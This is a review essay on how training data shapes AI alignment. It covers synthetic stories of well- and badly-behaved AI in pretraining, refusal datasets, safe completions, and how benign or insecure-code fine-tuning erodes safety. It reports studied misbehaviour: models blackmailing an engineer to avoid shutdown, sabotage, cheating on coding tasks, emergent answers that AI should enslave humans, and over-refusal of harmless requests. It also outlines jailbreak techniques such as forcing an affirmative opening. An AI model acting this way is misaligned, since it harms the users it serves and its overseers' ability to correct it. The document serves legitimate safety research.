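The web contains many stories about computers that lie, seize power or refuse to be switched off, and serious research on whether real systems might do the same. A model told it is an AI may draw on this material to predict how it should act. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text makes models misaligned, meaning inclined to act against the aims of the people who build and use them.

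The experiment used models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text. One model was trained on the ordinary data, and another on the same data after a keyword filter had removed about 9% of the pretraining documents. The filter removed nearly everything about AI and many pages on other subjects, since a single use of "transformer" was enough to exclude a page. Two more models were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic text, which showed AI systems behaving well in one case and badly in the other.

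The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic training documents covered the same situations. It wrote the other 1,503 from a textbook, and the team made no training documents for these.

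The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The post-training figures are for models told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matched questions | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
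| Well-behaved AIs added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |

Random answers would score 50%, so the unfiltered base model's 45% may partly reflect guessing. Filtering out text about AI still reduced misaligned choices, unlike the safe-only training in Maini and colleagues' experiment. Adding stories of good behaviour reduced them much further, including on the held-out questions. Doing both lowered the base model's rate to 4% on the matched questions, but filtering made little difference after post-training.

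This test does not measure how filtering affects a model's understanding of AI. In a comment on *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers said they did not expect to recommend removing text about AI, because models would then understand the subject much less well. Such a model would be less useful to a safety researcher, or to an official trying to understand the risks. The additions also lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

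The last row of the table shows that the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour did slightly worse than the baseline on the matched questions before post-training, but clearly better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct a behaviour that the model has already learned to represent, as Li and colleagues argued for toxicity.

Other versions of the experiment complicate this explanation. When Tice and colleagues added the bad stories only in midtraining, or only in a short stage afterwards, the models still made misaligned choices 42% to 43% of the time after post-training, compared with 33.5% for the baseline. Exposure throughout training may have a different effect from exposure near the end, but they trained only one model of each kind. They also could not explain why the model with bad stories throughout began to improve early in midtraining,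 while it was still being trained on them. Adding stories of bad behaviour to a real model would be unwise on this evidence.

Good stories worked well even when added late. Using half a billion tokens of them in the short final stage led to 9.4% misaligned choices after post-training, almost the same rate as spreading eleven times as many tokens throughout. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model without repeating the expensive part of its training.

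The first write-up of *Alignment Pretraining* also reported that benign fine-tuning undid post-training and returned models to the tendencies they had learned earlier. The team withdrew this claim after a larger test, in which models mostly kept their post-training level of alignment.

### Training documents built from the test

Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 good-behaviour documents per matched question on average. A model trained on these documents could do well on the matched questions by learning which answer goes with each kind of situation, without becoming more inclined to behave well elsewhere. The held-out questions only partly rule this out, because one model wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on similar themes.

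The team's results with fiction suggest that the resemblance mattered. Adding novels and stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, reduced misaligned choices much less than adding the documents built from the questions. Tice and colleagues accept that similarity to the test may be the main reason, although many of the stories' tokens also went to plot and scenery.

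OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of good stories, another on bad ones and a third on neither. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller. In chat tests, the model trained on good stories and the one trained on bad stories mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, such as on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI notes that other kinds of document, or more of them, might work better. Its results still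 seriously weaken the claim that these stories give a model generally better tendencies.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a job in which a model chooses ships for trade routes, and added 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a fairness charter even when a cheaper ship is available. They then fine-tuned the largest model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

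Replacing just 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. The model recited and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

The added documents also helped fairly little with rules that the fine-tuning left out. When fine-tuned only on examples of the other rules, the largest model followed two omitted rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never been trained on the charter. The gain shrank when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone following them. This is a problem for developers who hope added text will cover situations that nobody has thought to demonstrate.

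*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports another gap between a model's statements and its behaviour. Researchers used synthetic documents to teach a model that exploiting flaws in its training tasks was compatible with being well behaved, hoping to stop the habit from spreading into wider misconduct. The model expressed this belief even under hostile questioning, but the documents did not prevent the wider misconduct.

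### The writer model's judgments

Adding text had more effect than removing it in both Maini and colleagues' experiment and Tice and colleagues' base models. This is probably because deletion only removes bad examples, while an added refusal or story about an honest machine shows the model what to do instead. But when another model generates the added text, any mistakes and opinions in it become part of the training data.

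In the Duluth postcard example, the published opening of the rewritten version leaves out the city, the year and the trade in souvenirs. It also puts the victims in trees, which the original caption does not mention. A model trained on it would learn a gentler and less accurate account of the event. Nobody can check 100 billion tokens for errors like this. A style meant for schoolchildren also may not suit a historian or a police officer.

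Choosing what to rewrite also involves judgment. The rubric treats a passing reference to religion as slightly unsafe, so a developer who applied it to the whole web would replace much ordinary writing with one model's cautious version. Minder and colleagues' notes had a visible effect of this kind. Their models trained with early notes ranked truthfulness and justice highest, whereas their other models favoured learning and creativity. The team's aims are written in a constitution, so people can dispute them, but a writer model's unstated habits are harder to find.

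Using the same model to check the text does not solve this. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Claude Opus 5 generates synthetic documents, rewrites them and scores them. The researchers chose it because it was Anthropic's "most aligned" model at the time. If it has a blind spot, it could leave something out of a document and still give the document a high score. Tice and colleagues used six different models to write their documents, which should dilute any one model's habits but cannot remove a bias they all share.

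A more speculative worry is that capable models will notice what the added text is for. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an online post, suggests that a model aware of its own situation might come to distrust developers who had trained it on flattering stories about AI. A reply argues that for this to happen, the model would probably have to recognise the stories during pretraining or recall them in detail later, and that it would have no reason to single them out from the other synthetic text it had read. Neither offers experimental evidence.

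Rewriting does not necessarily protect privacy either. In Maini and colleagues' rubric, a page that reveals someone's private details scores 5 and becomes a conversation in which the assistant refuses a request. The model's instructions are to write a request containing "problematic elements from the original text", and they do not include removing names or addresses. The request may therefore repeat the private details even if the assistant refuses to help with the breach of privacy. A developer that also wants to minimise personal data has to ask for that explicitly, as Reflection did when it rewrote forum threads for Beam.

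## How much refusal training data is needed, and how varied it must be

Adding safety text to pretraining takes billions of tokens, but in post-training a developer can change how a model responds to harmful requests with a few hundred examples, which one person could read in a day. A set that small should be easy to reconcile with data minimisation, especially if it contains no private conversations. But a few hundred similar examples tend to make a model refuse too much, and they may do little for situations unlike the ones they cover.

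### What a refusal dataset contains

A refusal dataset pairs requests with the replies the developer wants. Its core is harmful requests paired with refusals. A better dataset also includes harmless requests that share words or structure with harmful ones, paired with full answers. It may also include disguised requests, such as a request for help with fraud presented as a scene in a play, and conversations in which the first four questions are innocent and the model should refuse the fifth.

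In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) distinguish between two signals in a request, what the person wants and the words they use. The table shows what happens if a model attends only to the words.

| | Alarming words | Ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | "How do I blow up a house?" The model refuses, correctly. | "Write a text from a courier asking for a £2 customs fee." The model answers, wrongly. |
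| Harmless request | "How do I blow up a balloon?" The model refuses, wrongly. | "How do I bake bread?" The model answers, correctly. |

A dataset of only blunt harmful requests and everyday harmless ones leaves out harmless requests that sound harmful and harmful requests disguised as harmless ones. Without them, a model can handle every example correctly by judging the wording alone, so training doesn't push the model to learn anything harder.

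Kim and Kim's experiment shows the effect of leaving out look-alikes. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. The harmful requests came from a dataset that Bianchi and colleagues released in 2023, which has no over-refusal examples, as *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) points out. After fine-tuning, one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in each of two sets. But it also declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, and it properly answered just 39% of the harmless requests in XSTest and 41% of those in OKTest, two over-refusal tests made up of look-alikes.

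Adding more everyday requests to the training data does not stop models from refusing harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset with 248 harmless requests built around refusal-triggering phrases from the harmful examples. Words like "inject", "drop" and "execute" sound dangerous but are routine in database work. Models trained with Alpaca refused many harmless requests. Models trained with the 248 matched requests refused far fewer and still became safer.

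Look-alikes can also resemble jailbreaks. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests models on harmless requests structured like an attack, such as an elaborate role-play. A model that has learned to refuse every elaborate role-play would do well on a jailbreak test but badly on these requests.

### The first few words of a refusal

Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that mixing a few hundred safety examples into ordinary fine-tuning data made a model much less likely to comply with harmful requests, but that larger amounts could make it refuse harmless ones. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also reports that as the number of safety examples rose, the safety gains shrank and models refused more of the harmless requests in XSTest.

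This may be partly because a model has to change little to refuse. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training often alters mainly the first few tokens of an answer, and Sam and colleagues cite this result as one reason to begin safety training during pretraining. Most refusals in training data open with a phrase like "I'm sorry, but I can't", and once the model has produced those words, a refusal is the natural continuation. If an attacker gets it to start with "Sure, here is how" instead, the rest of the answer may be much the same as before safety training. Later fine-tuning can also undo such a small change.

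Kim and Kim tested the effect of the stock phrase. They had another model split each refusal into the phrase and the reason for refusing, then trained on different arrangements of the two, keeping the harmful requests the same. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The two figures in each cell come from separate tests.

| Form of the training reply | Harmful requests answered | Look-alikes answered |
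|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reason | 2% / 2% | 39% / 41% |
| Reason, then stock phrase | 2% / 4% | 60% / 54% |
| Stock phrase only | 3% / 2% | 48% / 44% |
| Reason only | 2% / 6% | 71% / 60% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4% / 5% | 80% / 72% |

Removing the stock phrase greatly reduced over-refusal without adding any examples. Kim and Kim argue that when a stock phrase is repeated across hundreds of examples, the model learns to associate it with surface features of the requests, such as the word "blow", whereas a reason such as "counterfeiting money is illegal" directs the model to what is wrong with a particular request. The pattern persisted with larger safety datasets.

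Leaving out the stock phrase reduced safety slightly. Another model, Mistral 7B, complied with none of one set of harmful requests when its training replies opened with the phrase, but with 8% when they gave only a reason naming the act. But on jailbreaks, reasons alone worked about as well as reasons with the phrase. Across four jailbreak tests, Llama complied with an average of 20% of requests when trained on reasons alone, 21% when trained on reasons with the phrase, and 25% when trained on the phrase alone.

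### Small sets chosen from large ones

Several recent experiments have drastically cut the number of safety examples, mostly for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that safety datasets for these models have shrunk from 40,000 examples to about 1,000, and reports an experiment with only ten. Those ten were enough to make a model refuse harmful requests, but the model also refused many harmless ones, because all ten examples contained harmful requests and the replies followed a fixed template.

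*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a way to choose training examples by looking inside the model. Some reasoning models seem to recognise a harmful request while thinking, and then become less likely to refuse just before they answer. The researchers chose the examples where the likelihood of refusal dropped most steeply. Training on 700 of them gave about the same safety as training on all 40,000. Reaching a similar result took 5,616 examples when another language model selected them, and 21,566 when they were selected by simple rules.

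The order of the examples matters too. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), preference training that presented examples in stages of difficulty matched or beat ordinary training on the full dataset with only 75% of the data. On a dataset four times as large, it needed only half the data to do so.

These results don't show that a developer can start by collecting only a small amount of data, though they make a small training set look easy to justify. *STAR-1* (2025) started with 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources, reduced them to 41,000 and then selected about 1,000, keeping all eight of its categories of harm. If the large pool contained real users' messages, the developer would have to collect and examine them all before it knew which ones to keep. It could then delete the rest, which would limit the risk of a breach, but it would need a fresh pool once attackers changed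 their methods.

A pool can also come from sources other than users. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, built one called Egida from nine public datasets. It has 2,949 dangerous requests, about two-thirds of them written by machines. The team labelled these with 27 topics and then rewrote them using jailbreak templates and another language model, for a total of 61,830. This added variety in phrasing with little extra effort, but the underlying requests were still the same 2,949.

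Egida also directly tests how far the benefits of varied training data carry over to topics and attack styles left out of training. The training topics included violent crime, cybercrime and hate, while the test topics were illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes such as fraud, and health. One training attack put the request in the past tense, and another hid it in Python code. The test attacks included a well-known prompt that tells the model to play a character with no rules.

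The team trained four open-weight models with DPO, the form of preference training used in the 4chan experiment. Each pair contrasted one of the model's own unsafe answers with a safe answer from another model. Training on about 2,000 pairs reduced attack success rates by 10% to 30%, after which the most successful unseen attack style worked about 5% of the time. Training cost $3 for the smaller models and $20 for the largest.

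That is encouraging, but the 2,000 examples were added to four models that had already been through their developers' own safety training, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues note that preference datasets at large developers often contain millions of examples. The low final figure also depends on an automated judge, which agreed with human raters on about 78% of answers, slightly more often than the humans agreed with each other. Kim and Kim's 256 examples are better evidence that a little data can have a large effect, because they started with base models, although even those may have learned refusals from web text.

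These studies don't clearly show how much variety a developer needs, because most of them change the number of examples and the way of choosing them at the same time. Their results are more consistent on which gaps cause problems. A training set with no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones leads to over-refusal at both ten and 256 examples, and adding thousands of unrelated harmless requests doesn't fix it.

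### Cohere's balance

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, balances the refusals in its training data with two kinds of harmless request, according to its technical report *Command A* (2025). One asks for information about a dangerous subject, such as statistics on self-harm. The other resembles an unsafe prompt in vocabulary and structure but is about something else.

To vary the data, Cohere has language models write replies in the voices of people with different identities and beliefs, and reword existing replies without changing their meaning. The rewording also removes apologies, because Cohere does not want the model to apologise for refusing to produce unsafe content. Human annotators, some in-house and some from specialist suppliers, label part of the data.

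Cohere separates the examples that call for a refusal from those that call for an answer so that it can adjust each set independently. It found that fine-tuning on example replies was the more efficient way to make a model safe, and that preference training was crucial for limiting over-refusal. In the preference stage, it therefore uses both at once with equal weight, applying fine-tuning to the safety examples and preference training to the helpful ones. But the biggest improvement in safe and helpful answers came from a final round of training on general human preferences, so counting only the examples labelled "safety" understates the amount of data involved.

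Whether a model should answer a harmless question that resembles a harmful one can also depend on the customer. By default, Command A should give factual information about self-harm or violence, but a business can switch on a strict mode in which the model avoids these subjects altogether. The model should then answer a question about suicide rates by default but refuse it in strict mode, so it has to learn which instructions apply.

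### Training on partial answers

Many requests call for something between a refusal and a full answer. A question about how thieves get into modern cars may come from a worried owner, a novelist or a thief, and a general answer could help the first two without helping the thief much. If the training data has only refusals and full answers, someone must choose one of them for this question.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how training a model either to refuse or to comply can work badly. They gave OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, two versions of a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. Both versions asked for the same figures, but o3 answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. It judged the question by its apparent intent, although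 any danger lay in the answer.

OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5 in August 2025, is to train on "safe completions". The model can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse and suggest something else. It first learns these three responses from examples. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one scoring model rates the safety s of each reply from 0 to 1, and another rates its helpfulness h on the same scale. The reward is

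r = h × s

The figures below are invented, but they show how this works for the question about car thieves.

| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Overview of common methods, with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| The same overview with too much detail about one method | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Full instructions for a particular car | 1 | 0 | 0 |

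A refuse-or-comply label would be the same for the second and fourth replies, since both comply. The graded reward gives them different scores and penalises a small mistake less than a serious one. This is much closer to the calibrated judgment that Beam lacked on delicate requests.

OpenAI's method also needs a different kind of data. Each request belongs to a category of harm, and each category has a written policy on what a reply may contain. To produce training examples, OpenAI gives a model the request and the policy, records its reasoning and answer, discards unsafe answers, and removes the policy from the prompt before training. Nobody has to write thousands of ideal replies by hand, but the policy has to define where an overview becomes instructions, and the scoring models have to grade severity reliably. A set of flagrantly harmful requests would be of little use, because the method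 matters most for requests that are neither clearly harmless nor clearly harmful.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models in the same way and with the same amount of safety training, but one on safe completions and the other on refusals. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest. It did slightly worse on plainly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though the researchers suggest that these extra failures were mostly minor.

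The safe-completion model's helpfulness score on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this increase comes from the scoring method, which by definition gives a flat refusal the lowest score. A separate comparison by human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, is more convincing. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They also found its reply more helpful 53% of the time, compared with 30% for the other model's.

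GPT-5's unsafe answers about dangerous biology were also less serious than o3's. The graders rated 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

### Advice, stories and a constitution

A model that acts for its user, by reading email or running programs, faces choices that no refusal dataset covers. Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behaviour in the Claude 4 models mainly to a lack of variety in their safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. The researchers think the model, in an unfamiliar situation, fell back on what it had learned in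 pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

The team first tried training on similar situations. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by acting unethically. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not, then tested whether the model would blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then tried better-written responses, more data, and a very different dataset in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice.

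| Training data | Tokens | Average misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with responses that discuss the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data was as effective as a set 28 times its size and, more importantly, its effects carried over better to new situations. Anthropic also runs a broader automated audit, which looks for misconduct in many situations unlike the three tests. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, but the model trained on advice had the best overall score. A company that had trained only on test-like scenarios could have concluded from its tests that the problem was solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such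 scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added data. Like Kim and Kim's reasons for refusing, the rewritten replies gave the model more to learn from than a correct decision alone.

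Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on much larger sets of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, followed by a short course of ordinary chat training. Training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and a mixture with more emphasis on positive stories cut it from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although many of the stories were about everyday events such as a difficult conversation. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

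Even superficial variety in the training data made performance on the ethical tests improve faster. The team took existing training conversations containing harmful requests, left the requests unchanged, and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed.

The main advantage for data minimisation is that Claude wrote the dilemmas as well as the advice, so producing the 3 million tokens did not require real people's accounts of their own dilemmas. However, according to the team's instructions for improving the data, the invented users introduce themselves by name, explain too much and organise their messages too neatly. To correct this, a developer needs some knowledge of how real people write to a chatbot.

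The final set's small size also doesn't reflect how much trial and error went into finding it. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets on the same tests and report the advice data as the best, so its result on those tests probably somewhat overstates how well it works. The broader audit is a better check, but it also covers a limited range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

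### How far safety training carries over

OpenAI has similar evidence from reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's ordinary training with invented conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. Its scores were an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53, though it was significantly worse on three.

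They also tested whether the conversations had to cover the subject where the developer wanted better behaviour. A model whose 5% came entirely from health conversations improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of cheating at programming. Another, trained without any health or science conversations, still improved on health and mental-health tests. If this holds more widely, a developer could improve answers on a sensitive subject without collecting many conversations about it.

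Training aimed at a particular failure can also generalise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against and in multi-turn audits. Unlike the training on Anthropic's test-like scenarios, this setup required the agents to improve results on several tests of each failure at once, which may have discouraged narrow solutions.

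Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is less optimistic. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This was seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and by then Anthropic had been using that paper's methods in every new Claude model since Opus 4.5.

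The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues describe the best of many datasets and report several that failed, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Even in the successful experiments, models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests that the training had not fully worked. A small number of contrary examples can also undo most of such training, as happened in Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment.

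A model's earlier training also makes a difference. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on first. A set of 3 million tokens that works for one model may therefore be much less effective for another, and a developer who borrows it would have to repeat the broader audit to find out.

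## Fine-tuning on narrow data and the loss of safe behaviour

A model's training often continues after its developer has finished with it. Companies such as OpenAI let customers upload examples and fine-tune a private copy, and anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model. Suppose an insurer wants a chatbot that extracts the date, place and cost from claims. To comply with data minimisation, it might fine-tune a model on 1,000 past claims with the names removed, and nothing else. These claims are harmless, but fine-tuning on harmless data can still make a model more willing to help someone commit fraud.

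### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues reported this effect in 2023, when they fine-tuned chatbots on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions, and the chatbots became more likely to answer harmful requests. A year later, He and colleagues traced the damage to a small part of the data. As Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) recount in *Follow the Gradient*, fine-tuning on 100 selected benign examples raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. A disproportionate number of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions, which may be part of the reason school mathematics undid so much of the safety training in Maini and colleagues' models.

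Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, looked for the change inside the model. They took 100 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the model's internal activity for both. The average difference in activity gave them a "compliance direction", much like the toxic direction in the 4chan experiment.

After benign fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B could still clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but its internal activity on harmful requests had moved further in the compliance direction. Fine-tuning apparently made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests without removing its ability to detect them.

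### Scoring examples by compliance

Zhang and colleagues use the same direction to find the examples that do the damage. Let h(y′) be the model's average internal activity for the answer in the dataset, h(y) its activity for the answer it would have written itself, and v the compliance direction, with length 1. The score is

shift = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v

A high score means that training on the example would push the model towards compliance. To save time, the team estimated h(y) from the model's activity at the end of the prompt instead of having it write an answer. Scoring 10,000 examples took half an hour on one chip.

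They then removed the highest-scoring 2,000 of 10,000 Alpaca examples and fine-tuned three models on the rest. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to a set of direct harmful requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After all 10,000 examples | After the remaining 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 61.75% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.5% | 61.75% | 26.75% |

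DataShield's filtering prevented more than half of the damage in each model. Removing examples explains little of this by itself, because when an older method chose the 2,000 examples to remove, Llama 3.1 still gave harmful answers 58.25% of the time. But even after DataShield's filtering, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 were nearly three times as likely to give a harmful answer as before fine-tuning. On the Dolly dataset, filtering reduced Llama 3.1's rate of harmful answers only from 80.5% to 47%.

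Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the same data harmed Llama 3 much less than the other two models. The models' original safety training differed, which may be enough to explain the gap. The damage may also depend on how far the training answers are from what a model would have written anyway, since an answer close to one model's usual style may be far from another's.

The riskiest Dolly examples tended to have long answers to open-ended questions, such as a personal reflection on the joys and miseries of being a parent. The least risky examples involved sorting items into categories, extracting information or answering a question about a supplied passage. The insurer's claims data belong to this safer group, but a dataset of friendly advice to customers would not. Dolly is also not entirely benign, since one of the published high-risk examples explains how to fake a fever to get out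 of school.

### Scoring examples by their gradients

Reddy and colleagues compare examples by their gradients. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change each of the model's parameters. Two examples can have similar gradients, and so change the model in similar ways, even if their texts have nothing in common.

The team collected 43,469 unsafe answers from a public safety dataset and grouped them into clusters. For a training example x and a cluster c, the score is

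score(x, c) = average of G_x · G_t, taken over the unsafe answers t in c

Here G_x and G_t are the two gradients, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model had only two parameters and an unsafe answer had the gradient (2, −1). A training example with the gradient (3, −2) would score 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−2) = 8, so it would push the model in a similar direction. An example with the gradient (−1, 2) would score −4 and push the model the other way.

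Real gradients have as many entries as the model has parameters, so the researchers used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, calculated gradients only for its last four blocks of layers, and compressed the result for each layer to 64 numbers. This let them process Tulu 3, a popular post-training dataset with 939,343 examples, in about an hour on eight chips.

They removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores and trained four models on the rest. For comparison, they also removed 20% at random and 20% chosen by a language model using Maini and colleagues' safety rubric. The table shows attack success rates for an automated jailbreak of the kind used in the 4chan experiment.

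| Model | All data | Random removal | Removal by rubric | Removal by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Removing examples based on their content hardly helped the three small models, while removing them based on gradients lowered the rate by 7 to 11 percentage points. For the larger Llama, all three kinds of removal, including random removal, lowered the rate, and the gradient method beat random removal by less than 3 points. Success rates for a harder attack, which builds up over several turns of conversation, fell by 3 to 7 points, and over-refusal changed little.

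When the team raised the share of data removed to 40%, the attack success rate for Llama 3.2 1B went back up to 39%, about the same as with no filtering. They suspect that the filter had begun to discard examples that support safety. Even at 20%, it removed about two-fifths of the examples in two collections meant to teach safe behaviour. In the published examples, the filter discarded a refusal that only apologised and kept one that suggested a legal alternative. This fits Kim and Kim's finding that models learn less from a stock phrase than from a reason.

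The two methods flag different kinds of examples as risky. Reddy and colleagues' filter tended to remove direct answers, such as simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems, as well as records of program crashes. In six of the 11 main parts of Tulu 3, the removed examples were clearly shorter than the rest. Zhang and colleagues' risky examples were longer. The two studies used different datasets and models, and both findings are correlational, so a developer can't yet replace the scoring with a simple rule such as "leave out long answers".

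### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also make a model broadly misaligned while leaving its refusals mostly intact. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a *Nature* paper that extends work they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. Neither the request nor the answer mentioned the flaw.

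As expected, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. After the same fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

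They compared the insecure-code models with three controls:

- Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned.
- Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but showed no similar misbehaviour elsewhere. The insecure-code models typically still refused such requests.
- Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class, did not become broadly misaligned either.

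The most informative control is the one in which users asked for flawed code for a lesson, because only the requests changed. Supplying flawed code for a lesson is helpful, but slipping it into a program someone intends to use betrays their trust. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its answers.

A company practising data minimisation might cut its users' messages down to the bare technical question. If it also cut the sentence "I need this for a security course", it could turn a harmless training example into a damaging one. The experiment did not test this kind of trimming, but the control makes it a reasonable concern.

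Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, and found misalignment rates of up to 40%. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* reports that a model that learns to cheat during a developer's own reinforcement learning can also go on to attempt sabotage.

The effect of ordinary human mistakes is less clear. Most of the datasets in these experiments were at least partly synthetic. When one team used incorrect answers written by people, the model became misaligned, but mainly where it also became incoherent. A software company that fine-tunes a model on its own old, buggy code may therefore face a smaller risk than the GPT-4o result suggests.

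The standard questions can also miss the problem. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python code, every insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers, including some that had seemed unaffected. A company that tested its fine-tuned model only in ordinary conversation might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

### Explanations and remedies

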